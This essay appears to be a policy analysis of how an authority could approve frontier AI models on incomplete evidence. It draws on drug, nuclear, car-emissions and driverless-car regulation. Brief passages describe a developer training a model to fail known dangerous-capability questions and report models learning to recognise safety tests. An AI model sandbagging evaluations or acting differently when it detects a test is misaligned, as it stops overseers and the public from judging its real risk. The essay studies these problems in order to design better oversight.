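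AI companies appear to lose little by withholding information. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle of the transparency index. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid the lowest ranks but gain little from being the most open.

An authority can give developers a reason to publish even if customers don't. If it treats Heron as able to help a novice make a biological weapon until a trial shows otherwise, the developer must either run the trial or use the safeguards that such a dangerous model would need. This requires only the authority to be sceptical, not millions of customers. But the authority would treat a small company that can't afford a trial the same as a large one that hides a bad result. Public funding for the tests would reduce that unfairness.

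### Working to the test

The more a requirement matters, the more effort companies will put into meeting it, and some of that effort won't make anything safer. For example, until 2017 the EU measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a fixed laboratory cycle, and manufacturers knew exactly what speeds the car would drive and for how long. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *From Laboratory to Road* reports found that cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 percent more by 2015.

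Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell 29 percent, from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120. If we add the gap, emissions on the road fell only 8 percent, from about 185 grams to 170. The gap grew over time, whereas an unrealistic test could explain only a constant gap. Manufacturers had learned to use the test's tolerances, for example by preparing the tyres and reducing the weight of the test car. Some of the growth had other causes, such as equipment that was switched off during the test.

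A written safety argument can also miss the danger it was meant to find. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence's project team and the contractor QinetiQ had worked on the aircraft's safety case for several years. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger that destroyed the aircraft. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

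Requirements for AI could produce the same attitude. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common way to present AI test results, warns that developers may use a high score for complete documentation as evidence that their tests were rigorous. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies could treat their proposed disclosures as the maximum instead of the minimum. A developer that would have published 20 facts might stop at the required 15.

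In AI, known test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then repeat an answer from that data that it couldn't have produced itself. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then gave the model its own contamination-free software engineering test, and GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on the benchmark questions. Z.ai may have concentrated on the skills that public tests measure, or CAISI's test may measure somewhat different skills. But a customer who relied on the public scores would have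 expected too much of the model.

On tests for dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive, because a low score lets them release the model with fewer safeguards. Heron's developer could train it to fail the known biology questions while it still answered similar ones correctly. The public score would then make Heron look safer than it is.

### Public criteria, secret questions

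The authority can publish what it tests for and keep the actual questions secret. For biology, it would publish the threat model, the skills it tests, the scoring method, the threshold and a few sample questions. Developers could then prepare good evidence and object to unreasonable standards, but they couldn't train a model on the actual questions. Similarly, people taking a driving test know they must be able to park and obey the signs, but they don't know what traffic they will meet.

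Europe adopted this approach for nitrogen oxides and some other car pollutants. Since 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a test on ordinary roads. The limits and the rules for a valid trip are public, but traffic and weather make every trip different. By contrast, the random draw in China's standard for AI services does little to stop a provider from preparing its model for the test, because the provider has seen the whole question bank.

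An authority can also compare scores on public and secret questions to look for gaming. Suppose Heron answers 40 percent of 200 public questions correctly and 50 percent of 200 secret ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 20 points, so the gap is barely distinguishable from chance. With 50 questions of each kind, a 10-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference. The secret questions might also simply be easier, so the authority should give both sets to human experts and to models whose developers have no stake in the result. If those groups score about the same on both sets and only Heron scores higher on the secret one, the developer should explain the gap.

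Secret questions don't stay secret for long. When an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record them. The authority would need strict rules on keeping these records, or its own copy of the model on secure computers. It could also retire questions after a few uses and publish those that aren't dangerous, so outsiders could check whether the test was fair.

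Whoever holds the test questions must also be independent of the company. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's expert panel recommended in November 2026 that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. METR staff member Rif Saurous had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. An auditor under such pressure might be tempted to hint at what the next test will contain.

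Keeping test questions secret works less well when a model can recognise a test it hasn't seen before. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models almost never recognised tests at first, but within a few months did so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* identifies the laboratory behind the finding as Neo Research. The authority would therefore also need test tasks that closely resemble ordinary work.

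For a safety case, the authority can publish the standard of evidence without revealing which claims it will check. Suppose a file makes 100 claims and 20 of them lack proper support. If an auditor picks ten at random and asks for the underlying records, the chance of finding at least one poorly supported claim is about 90 percent. The developer can't prepare only the ten that will be checked, because it doesn't know which they are. This check takes far less time than verifying the whole file, but it can't find a danger that the file never mentions. To find such omissions, the auditor needs people who know the technology well enough to ask what is missing.

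## Approving in stages or with conditions

A checklist can't produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. Some trials take years, and some facts about a product emerge only when people use it. An authority in this position doesn't have to choose between refusal and full approval. It has four other procedures, which people often confuse because each begins with an incomplete file. Here they are applied to Heron, whose biology trial is still missing:

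| Procedure | What the authority does | Who can use Heron before the trial ends | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling submission | Reads each part as it arrives, but decides only when it has everything | Nobody outside the company | EU review of Covid-19 vaccines |
| Staged approval | Permits a little at first, then more | A small group | California's permits for driverless cars |
| Conditional approval | Permits general use and sets a duty to finish the trial | Everyone | The FDA's accelerated approval |
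| Interim acceptance | Accepts the design in principle and lists the open issues | Nobody outside the company | Britain's assessment of reactor designs |

Rolling submission saves time without lowering the standard of evidence. The European Medicines Agency began to review the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 6 October 2020, while the main trial was still running. The companies formally applied on 1 December, and 20 days later the agency recommended a conditional authorisation. The vaccine therefore went through two of the four procedures at once. The FDA also accepts some applications in parts, but the time limit for its review doesn't start until the last part arrives.

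### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases in 1992, after patients had asked for a more flexible standard. The company can initially rely on a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. Doctors can then prescribe the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit, and can withdraw approval for that use if it doesn't.

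The early evidence can be limited. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The median first trial had 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 trials had no comparison group. A trial without a comparison group can show that tumours shrank, but not whether patients lived longer than they would have on another treatment.

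Tibau and colleagues also counted what became of every accelerated cancer approval from 1992 to 2022. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* did the same for all types of drug. Another study, described by RAPS (2024), followed 46 cancer approvals for more than five years:

| Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 1992–2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
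| Cancer drugs, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Cancer drugs, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Conversion took a median of 3.2 years for all drugs and 3.1 years for cancer drugs. Both figures leave out drugs still awaiting conversion, so the typical wait is probably longer.

Many confirmatory trials finish late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting verification in the United States were past their trial deadlines. In China, 4 of 78 were, although more of the Chinese approvals may have been too recent to have reached their deadlines. In the worst cases found by the US health department's inspector general, four companies were more than five years behind their original plans, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag*.

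A converted approval doesn't always mean patients benefit. Of the 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, the FDA converted 63 percent, but only 43 percent showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). The two percentages can differ because the FDA often accepts a surrogate in the confirmatory trial as well. Among the 102 conversions Tibau and colleagues studied, 34 drugs had been shown to help patients live longer. Only 35 of the trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

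When a drug fails, removing it can take years. For approvals granted between 1992 and 2011, the median withdrawal came about ten years after approval. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal then fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Some of that drop may not be real, because the study took place less than 9.9 years after the 2017 approvals and so couldn't count the slowest withdrawals.

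Withdrawing an approval can take years, as it did with Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011, and its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested this, and the approval did not end until April 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for about four years after the trial failed.

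Some of these drugs may do harm. The FDA approved olaparib for certain ovarian cancers in 2014 based on a trial with 137 patients and no comparison group. According to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, a later randomised trial found that the drug reduced survival compared with chemotherapy, and its maker voluntarily withdrew it for that use.

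### Starting the trial before approval

Approval can make a confirmatory trial harder to run. A patient who can get the drug from any cancer doctor has little reason to join a trial that might assign her to a different treatment. Companies also have less reason to finish the trial quickly once they can sell the drug. In a study covered by HCPLive, researchers wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

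In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The agency can also specify enrolment targets and a completion date, and has wider power to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025). Companies must report progress every six months.

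Tibau and colleagues' results support the idea. Drugs whose confirmatory trials had started by the time of approval converted to regular approval in a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. But a trial that starts earlier will normally finish earlier, and companies may start sooner with drugs they believe in. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much time the FDA would save by forcing a reluctant company to start its trial earlier.

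The FDA generally intends to use the new power, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025). Its draft guidance of January 2025 explains when a trial counts as under way, and Doherty (2025), in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Clinical Trials*, lists the main considerations as the timeline, the company's progress and enrolment. Registering a trial and hiring someone to run it is therefore not enough. Targeted Oncology (2025) notes that the FDA may make exceptions, especially if the trial depends on something that hasn't happened yet.

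The FDA had turned down a drug on these grounds before it published the guidance. In March 2024 Regeneron announced that the agency had declined to approve odronextamab, a treatment for two types of lymphoma. Regeneron said the only obstacle was enrolment in the confirmatory trials, and that the FDA had raised no problem with the drug's safety or efficacy. The company then enrolled enough patients in one of the trials for the FDA to accept a new application for one of the two lymphomas. The agency rejected that application in July 2025 because of problems at a contractor's factory.

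The requirement clearly got one trial moving, but patients had to wait for a drug that the FDA might otherwise have approved. It isn't yet clear whether the requirement makes late trials less common, because the count of 18 overdue drugs dates from August 2025 and most of those drugs probably won approval before the reform.

### Europe's one-year authorisations

The European Union approved odronextamab in August 2024, five months after the FDA had turned it down, through a procedure called conditional marketing authorisation. The procedure dates from 2006, and a drug has to meet four requirements:

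- its benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far;
- the company is likely to be able to supply the missing evidence;
- the drug meets a medical need that existing treatments don't;
- the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of approving it without that evidence.

In Europe, a drug's conditional authorisation lists the studies the company still owes and their due dates. It lasts for one year, and the company has to apply for renewal each time. A failed drug therefore loses its authorisation unless officials renew it, whereas in the United States it stays on the market until officials act to remove it.

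The European Medicines Agency counted 30 conditional authorisations in a review of the scheme's first ten years. Eleven had become standard authorisations, after four years on average, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two for commercial reasons. The agency hadn't had to revoke any.

An expiry date doesn't help much if officials renew the authorisation every year. Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. In September 2023 the agency's experts recommended against another renewal because the drug's benefit was still unconfirmed. The company asked for a re-examination, families campaigned to keep the drug, and the European Commission sent the question back to the experts. The authorisation didn't end until March 2025.

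### Building a reactor before the evidence is complete

An authority can avoid this kind of fight by withholding permission for the dangerous stage. American reactors have traditionally needed one permit to build and another to operate. Under 10 CFR 50.35, reproduced by FindLaw, the NRC may issue a construction permit before the applicant has supplied all the technical information. The applicant must describe the main features of the design, and the missing details must be ones that "can reasonably be left for later consideration". If a safety feature still needs research, the applicant must have a research programme that should settle the question before construction ends.

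According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2235*, the permit must also state the latest date for completing construction. It expires if the owner misses that date, unless the NRC extends it for good cause. To operate the plant, the owner must submit a final safety report and obtain the second licence. For the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, this report originally ran to five volumes, according to a court decision published by Justia. The regulator's staff and an independent advisory committee each reviewed it and asked for more information.

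A half-built reactor contains no nuclear fuel, so the public isn't exposed to radiation while the evidence is incomplete. But the owner risks a great deal of money, and critics have long argued that this puts pressure on the regulator to let the finished plant run.

The US Supreme Court considered that question in 1961, in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical*. Labour unions had challenged the permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit. In 1956, the regulator's own safety advisers had warned that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The court upheld the permit by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the company was building at its own risk and that the regulator would have to judge safety separately, whatever the company had spent. The dissenting judges doubted that the regulator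 could ignore so large an investment.

Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a significant release of radiation. The accident doesn't prove the dissenters right, because by then the reactor had also passed its second review. But an early regulatory paper in the NRC's files acknowledged that a company could finish building before it supplied the missing information. The paper proposed interim filings during construction. If one revealed a problem serious enough to block the operating licence, the regulator would suspend the permit or limit further spending on that part of the plant.

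Since 1989 companies have also been able to seek a combined licence, which covers construction and operation and requires much more evidence at the start. Oklo chose that route, and the NRC denied its incomplete application in 2022. Companies can still use the two-step procedure for less complete designs.

### Driverless cars and the suspension of Cruise

Driverless cars share the road with the public from the first stage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limits the danger with three permits. The first lets a company test its cars on public roads with a trained driver who can take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, provided the company has a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police. The third, for deployment, lets the public use the cars outside a test. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to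 charge passengers for rides.

In 2025 the DMV proposed minimum test distances for each stage, 50,000 miles for ordinary cars. That should be enough to reveal frequent mistakes. But if a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate is still about one in 17,000 miles, so the test would show almost nothing about rare, fatal crashes.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had all three permits by 2023. That August, the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

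On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits 22 days later. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the legal grounds, including that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

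The alleged misrepresentation concerned the dragging. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the agency said Cruise did not at first provide the full video of the incident, while Cruise said it had shared the material proactively and swiftly. Cruise later admitted in a federal criminal case to submitting a false report about the crash to influence an investigation.

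Because the permits were separate, the DMV could suspend Cruise's driverless permits without proving that driverless cars in general were dangerous. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, so it could have gone back a stage and continued to collect evidence. Instead, it stopped its driverless operations across the country, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

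A staged procedure also depends heavily on honest reports. The DMV widens or narrows a company's permission according to what happens on the road, but it learns much of that from the company. An AI developer that released Heron to a few hundred vetted users would know far more about their experiences than any authority would. The authority would need its own access to the incident records, or a way for users to report problems to it directly.

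### Britain's list of open issues

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses reactor designs before anyone builds them in Britain. Investors and future operators learn from this voluntary "generic design assessment" whether a design is likely to be acceptable, but it doesn't give anyone permission to build.

ONR's *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010) allows three results: full acceptance, no acceptance and interim acceptance. Interim acceptance is for a design that largely satisfies the regulator but still has significant problems. The regulator must be confident that the company can solve them all, and the company must submit a plan for each, stating what work it will do and how long this will take.

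The regulator accepted two reactor designs on this basis in December 2011. The government had wanted the assessments finished by the middle of that year, mainly for energy security, but World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011) reports that it had become clear halfway through that some technical problems would take longer. One design was the UK EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 open issues, from flooding inside the plant to the lessons of that year's Fukushima accident. The acceptance was valid for ten years, but the regulator said it wouldn't consent to safety-related construction of the reactor's central buildings until EDF and Areva had resolved all 31.

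They did so in a year. According to ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012), the regulator closed each issue separately and published a letter when it was satisfied. The companies made 82 design changes over the whole assessment. Making those changes after construction had started would have been much more expensive.

Westinghouse's AP1000 took far longer. It had 51 open issues, and ONR's *AP1000 Design Acceptance Confirmation* shows that work resumed only in 2014 and ended with full acceptance in March 2017. The difference probably has more to do with customers than with engineering. EDF had a site at Hinkley Point where it wanted to build, while Westinghouse had no British buyer in 2011. The ban on construction gave a strong reason to finish only to companies that were ready to build. The long pause did little harm to the public because no reactor had been built.

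The regulator now wants interim acceptance to be an exception. ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) warns that the design and the safety standards may both change during a long pause, which would mean reviewing earlier conclusions. It also separates open issues from "assessment findings", which are questions that don't prevent full acceptance. The designer may be unable to answer these yet because they depend on the site, the operator or tests of the finished plant. An AI authority could use the same distinction. Heron's missing biology trial would be an open issue because the developer could run it before release, while how often customers misuse Heron over a year would be an assessment finding.

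### The case for not waiting

Supporters of early approval argue that waiting also kills people. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, received a drug before its approval became regular or ended. The paper estimates that early access gave them 76,000 extra years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

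Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gains. More than half of the patients received drugs that hadn't been shown to extend life, and 17 percent received drugs for uses that later lost approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Each year of life gained cost about $26,000 in melanoma and $4.5 million in breast cancer.

A supporter can accept all of these figures and still argue that nobody knew beforehand which three approvals would do so much good, so waiting for proof would have delayed them along with the others. Critics can reply that the FDA might have kept most of the gains with a stricter standard, since some drugs looked much better than others from the start. Tibau and colleagues give the critics some support, finding that drugs rated low for clinical benefit at accelerated approval took a median of 3.8 years to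 convert, compared with 2.4 years for the rest.

The other argument for early approval is that some evidence can come only from real use. If none of 143 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, it could still affect up to about 2 percent of patients. Finding a side effect that occurs in one in 10,000 patients takes tens of thousands of patients. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

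This argument justifies limited use more easily than general use, and only if someone collects the evidence. A drug can be on sale for years without anyone learning whether it extends life, because doctors who prescribe it have no comparison group.

### What the more successful procedures had in common

The procedures differ in how many people they expose, whether the duty to supply evidence has a date, and what happens if the company doesn't supply it:

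| Procedure | Exposure while evidence is missing | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA accelerated approval | Any patient with the disease | Yes, but companies often miss it | The drug stays on sale |
| EU conditional authorisation | Any patient with the disease | Yes, with yearly renewal | The authorisation lapses |
| Two-step reactor licence | No radiation from the plant | Yes, for construction | The plant can't operate |
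| California's driverless-car permits | People near a limited number of cars | None | The company stays at its current stage |
| UK interim acceptance | None | In the company's plans; acceptance lasts ten years | Construction can't start |

Exposure has to stay small until the evidence is available. About 30,000 of the patients Naci and colleagues counted took drugs for uses that later lost approval, and the procedure set no limit on that number. A limit on users would be easier to defend for an AI model whose customers could use an older version in the meantime than for a cancer drug, where it would mean turning away dying patients.

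A deadline works better if the authority can see early that a company will miss it. EDF and Areva's plans listed the documents the companies would deliver on each issue, so the regulator could follow their progress through the year. The FDA's new enrolment targets serve the same purpose. If a trial needs 600 patients in two years and has 40 after six months, the agency can intervene long before the results are due.

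The consequence of missing the deadline should take effect without a new decision, and it should fall on the company rather than on its users. Britain's ban on construction met both requirements. The EU's yearly expiry is formally automatic, but for Translarna it meant taking a drug away from sick children, and officials took 18 months to let the expiry happen. An authority could reduce the pressure to delay by first stopping sales to new customers and letting existing customers keep using the product for a fixed time.

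Finally, someone must be able to take the product back. Cruise could order its whole driverless fleet off the road, but the FDA couldn't undo four years of Makena prescriptions. A developer that runs Heron on its own servers can switch it off within minutes. But if a hospital has rebuilt its appointment system around Heron, the authority will hesitate to withdraw permission unless the hospital has a tested way to work without it.

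## Choosing between refusal, staged release and conditional release

The choice between refusal, staged release and conditional release should depend on what evidence is missing and what harm could occur before the developer supplies it. A reviewer who refuses every incomplete application will delay useful products over trivial omissions, but always approving on conditions will eventually let a dangerous product reach millions of people.

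Health systems face a similar choice when they have to decide whether to pay for a new treatment on thin evidence. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) provides a checklist for choosing among four options: approve the treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues, or offer it only to patients in a study. The health system first judges whether the treatment is likely to be worth its cost. It then considers whether more research is worthwhile, whether that research could still happen after approval, and whether approval would commit money that can't be recovered. Even a treatment that is probably worth its cost may be better limited to study patients at first if general approval would make the study impossible or commit a lot of money permanently.

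### Five questions about a gap

A reviewer of AI models can ask similar questions about safety:

1. Could the missing item change the decision? If every plausible result would lead to the same decision, the reviewer can decide now and collect the item later.
2. How likely is the item to reveal a serious defect? The rest of the file, experience with similar models and the developer's reason for the gap all help to answer this.
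3. Would limited access limit the harm? It helps if the danger comes from malicious users, but much less if the model might attack other systems on its own.
4. Can the developer undo the release? It can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
5. Who loses if the item is late? If only the public does, the developer has little reason to finish on time.

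The most important missing item isn't always obvious. In *Decision uncertainty and value of further research*, Ciani, Epstein and colleagues (2018) studied a new way to repair complex bulges in the body's main artery. They found no randomised trial comparing it with open surgery. They estimated that the new operation roughly halved the odds of dying from surgery, but the plausible range ran from a 95 percent cut to a sixfold increase. They calculated that resolving every uncertainty would be worth at most £11.2 million to Britain over ten years. Most of the uncertainty came from deaths around the time of the operation, so a short trial might settle the matter without years of follow-up. Similarly, an AI authority may learn more from one three-week test than from the other five missing items together.

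Reviewers also need to consider gaps together. Suppose a file lacks three tests, and each has a 2 percent chance of revealing a serious defect. If the defects are independent, the chance of at least one serious defect is about 6 percent, which could be too high even if 2 percent is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to combine them.

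### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that full release of a model brings 20 units of benefit a month, and that a defective model does 400 units of harm a month. A limited release to vetted users keeps 10 percent of the benefit and 2 percent of the harm. If *p* is the chance that the model is defective, the average net value per month is:

- conditional full release: 20 − 400*p*
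- limited release: 2 − 8*p*
- refusal: 0

Full release is better than limited release when 20 − 400*p* > 2 − 8*p*, which is true when *p* is below about 4.6 percent. Limited release is better than refusal when 2 > 8*p*, which is true when *p* is below 25 percent. Above 25 percent, refusal is best.

| Chance of a defect | Full release | Limited release | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
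| 1% | 16 | 1.92 | 0 | Full release |
| 3% | 8 | 1.76 | 0 | Full release |
| 10% | −20 | 1.2 | 0 | Limited release |
| 30% | −100 | −0.4 | 0 | Refusal |

Limited release does well here only because it cuts harm much more than it cuts benefit. If it didn't reduce harm at all, its value would be 2 − 400*p*, always 18 units less than full release. The reviewer would then choose between full release and refusal, and would refuse if *p* were above 20/400, or 5 percent. The same would be true if limited release kept 10 percent of both the harm and the benefit, because its value would always be a tenth of the value of full release.

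Near the 4.6 percent threshold, underestimating *p* does much more harm than overestimating it. If the reviewer estimates *p* at 4 percent and chooses full release, the public gains 2.3 units a month over limited release when the estimate is right, but loses 21.2 units a month when the true figure is 10 percent. An estimate is more likely to be too low than too high if testers didn't try hard to bring out the model's abilities. The EU's Code of Practice therefore requires a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often leave this margin out.

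A developer that chooses the 20 and the 400 itself can make almost any release look worthwhile. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

### What a late test costs

So far, the example leaves out when the missing evidence arrives. Suppose a perfect test takes three months if the authority refuses release. If the model passes, the company releases it fully, and if it fails, nobody outside the company ever uses it. The average value after the test is therefore 20 × (1 − *p*) units a month, whichever procedure came before.

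At *p* = 3 percent, conditional full release is worth 8 units a month, so it gains 24 units over refusal in the first three months. But the test may take longer once the model is on sale. Each extra month brings the public 8 units instead of the 19.4 it would have had if the test were finished, a loss of 11.4. A delay of about 2.1 months (24/11.4) therefore cancels the early gain.

At *p* = 10 percent, so few people use the model that limited release gains only 1.2 units a month, or 3.6 over three months. Each month of delay loses 18 − 1.2 = 16.8 units. Limited release is therefore better than refusal only if it delays the test by less than 3.6/16.8 of a month, or about six days. If it takes staff away from the test for two weeks, the authority should have refused.

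Full release gives the developer the least reason to finish the test quickly. Suppose the developer earns $10 million a month from full release and $1 million from limited release, pays for none of the harm, and faces a 3 percent chance that the test will fail. Finishing the test a month sooner is then worth $9.7 million to the developer under refusal and $8.7 million under limited release. Under full release it is worth −$300,000, because the developer already has all the revenue and can only lose it by finishing the test. This may help explain why so many confirmatory drug trials finish late. Any automatic penalty for missing the deadline has to be large enough to reverse that incentive.

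The example rests on several assumptions:

- Harm builds up steadily and stops when the authority withdraws the model. One large disaster could happen on the first day.
- The test never makes mistakes. If it missed a fifth of defective models, waiting for it would be worth less, and at *p* = 3 percent full release could afford a slip of about 2.6 months.
- Nobody learns anything from use. If a limited release produced evidence that the laboratory couldn't, it would be worth more than the table suggests.
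- Benefits and harms can be added up. An authority may reasonably refuse a tiny chance of mass death even if the average comes out positive.

An authority can use the thresholds without agreeing on exact numbers. Its reviewers may be unable to say whether the chance of a defect is 9 or 14 percent but still all agree that it is well above 5 percent.

### Open weights can't be recalled

Once a model's weights are public, a failed test comes too late to stop the harm. By contrast, the 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that Washington could have a leading model switched off overnight, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. This was possible because Anthropic ran the model itself.

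The same invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people will use a model for 24 months before something better replaces it, and the perfect test again takes three months. Publishing the weights now is worth 24 × (20 − 400*p*), since a defective model keeps doing harm for the whole period. Waiting gives 21 months of safe use, worth 21 × 20 × (1 − *p*). Publishing now is better only when:

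480 − 9,600*p* > 420 − 420*p*, so *p* < 60/9,180 ≈ 0.65%

For a model that the developer could withdraw after a failed test, immediate full release would be better than waiting if the chance of a defect were at most 5 percent. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so the limit for them is almost eight times lower. Claxton and colleagues similarly concluded that unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait for the evidence before approving a treatment, even when approval looks worthwhile on average.

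Supporters can fairly argue that the benefits of open weights also last, since no company or government can take the model away from a hospital that depends on it. The calculation already counts a sound model's full benefit for as long as people use it. Supporters have a stronger argument if an equally dangerous model is already available to download, because the new one then adds much less than 400 units of harm, and the limit rises. The developer should have to show that the two models are comparable, including after further training.

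### Three incomplete files

Suppose an authority receives files for three imaginary models, Kestrel, Heron and Osprey. The chances of a defect are invented, and the benefits and harms come from the worked example.

| Model | What is missing | Chance of a serious defect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | The outside evaluator's written report | 1% | Conditional full release |
| Heron | The last three months of a biology trial | 10% | Limited release, if the trial is on schedule |
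| Osprey | A test of whether people can tamper with its open weights | 2% | Release on the developer's servers; refuse publication of the weights |

Kestrel runs on its developer's servers. An outside team has finished its cybersecurity tests and sent the raw results to the authority, but needs two more weeks to write its report. The results are reassuring, and the report will probably only explain them. The authority approves general use and orders the developer to stop accepting new customers if the report hasn't arrived after two weeks. If the report were late because the developer objected to its findings, the authority should instead ask the evaluators what the dispute is about and refuse the release until it knows.

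Heron's simpler tests suggest that it might help a novice make a biological weapon. Limited release makes sense because vetted hospitals and software firms have little use for dangerous biology answers, which the developer can block. But with a six-day margin, the authority should first check that the trial has enough participants and its own staff. It should refuse release if the developer hasn't recruited anyone yet, or if the main worry is that Heron attacks computers on its own.

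Osprey's developer tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge after training, a process called machine unlearning. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this isn't enough for open weights because unlearning suppresses a harmful capability in most situations, but attackers can easily restore it, for instance by training the model a little further. A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training. Emerging evidence suggests that this works better in complex fields such as science, although filtering is expensive and imperfect. The reviewer should therefore estimate a higher risk for a model that has unlearned virology than for one that never learned it.

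In the missing test, independent specialists would have a fixed amount of time and computing power to restore Osprey's biological knowledge, and would then ask it the biology questions again. The 2 percent chance of a defect is low enough for use on the developer's servers but about three times too high for publishing the weights. The authority can't offer a limited release of the weights as a compromise, because a single vetted user could leak them to everyone.

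### Is an FDA for AI a good idea?

The procedure assumes that an authority can block a release, as the FDA can for drugs. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined that idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call it approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and get a government licence before it can sell a product. They think a simple copy of drug regulation would fit frontier AI poorly, for four reasons:

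- It is hard to define the product. A drug is a particular substance, while a model's abilities change with its tools, instructions and updates.
- Nobody may be able to put a probability on some of the harms, or even list them all.
- The risks can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, but an AI system can hurt people who have never used it.
- Many companies share the work. One may train the model, another adapt it and a third connect it to a hospital's records.

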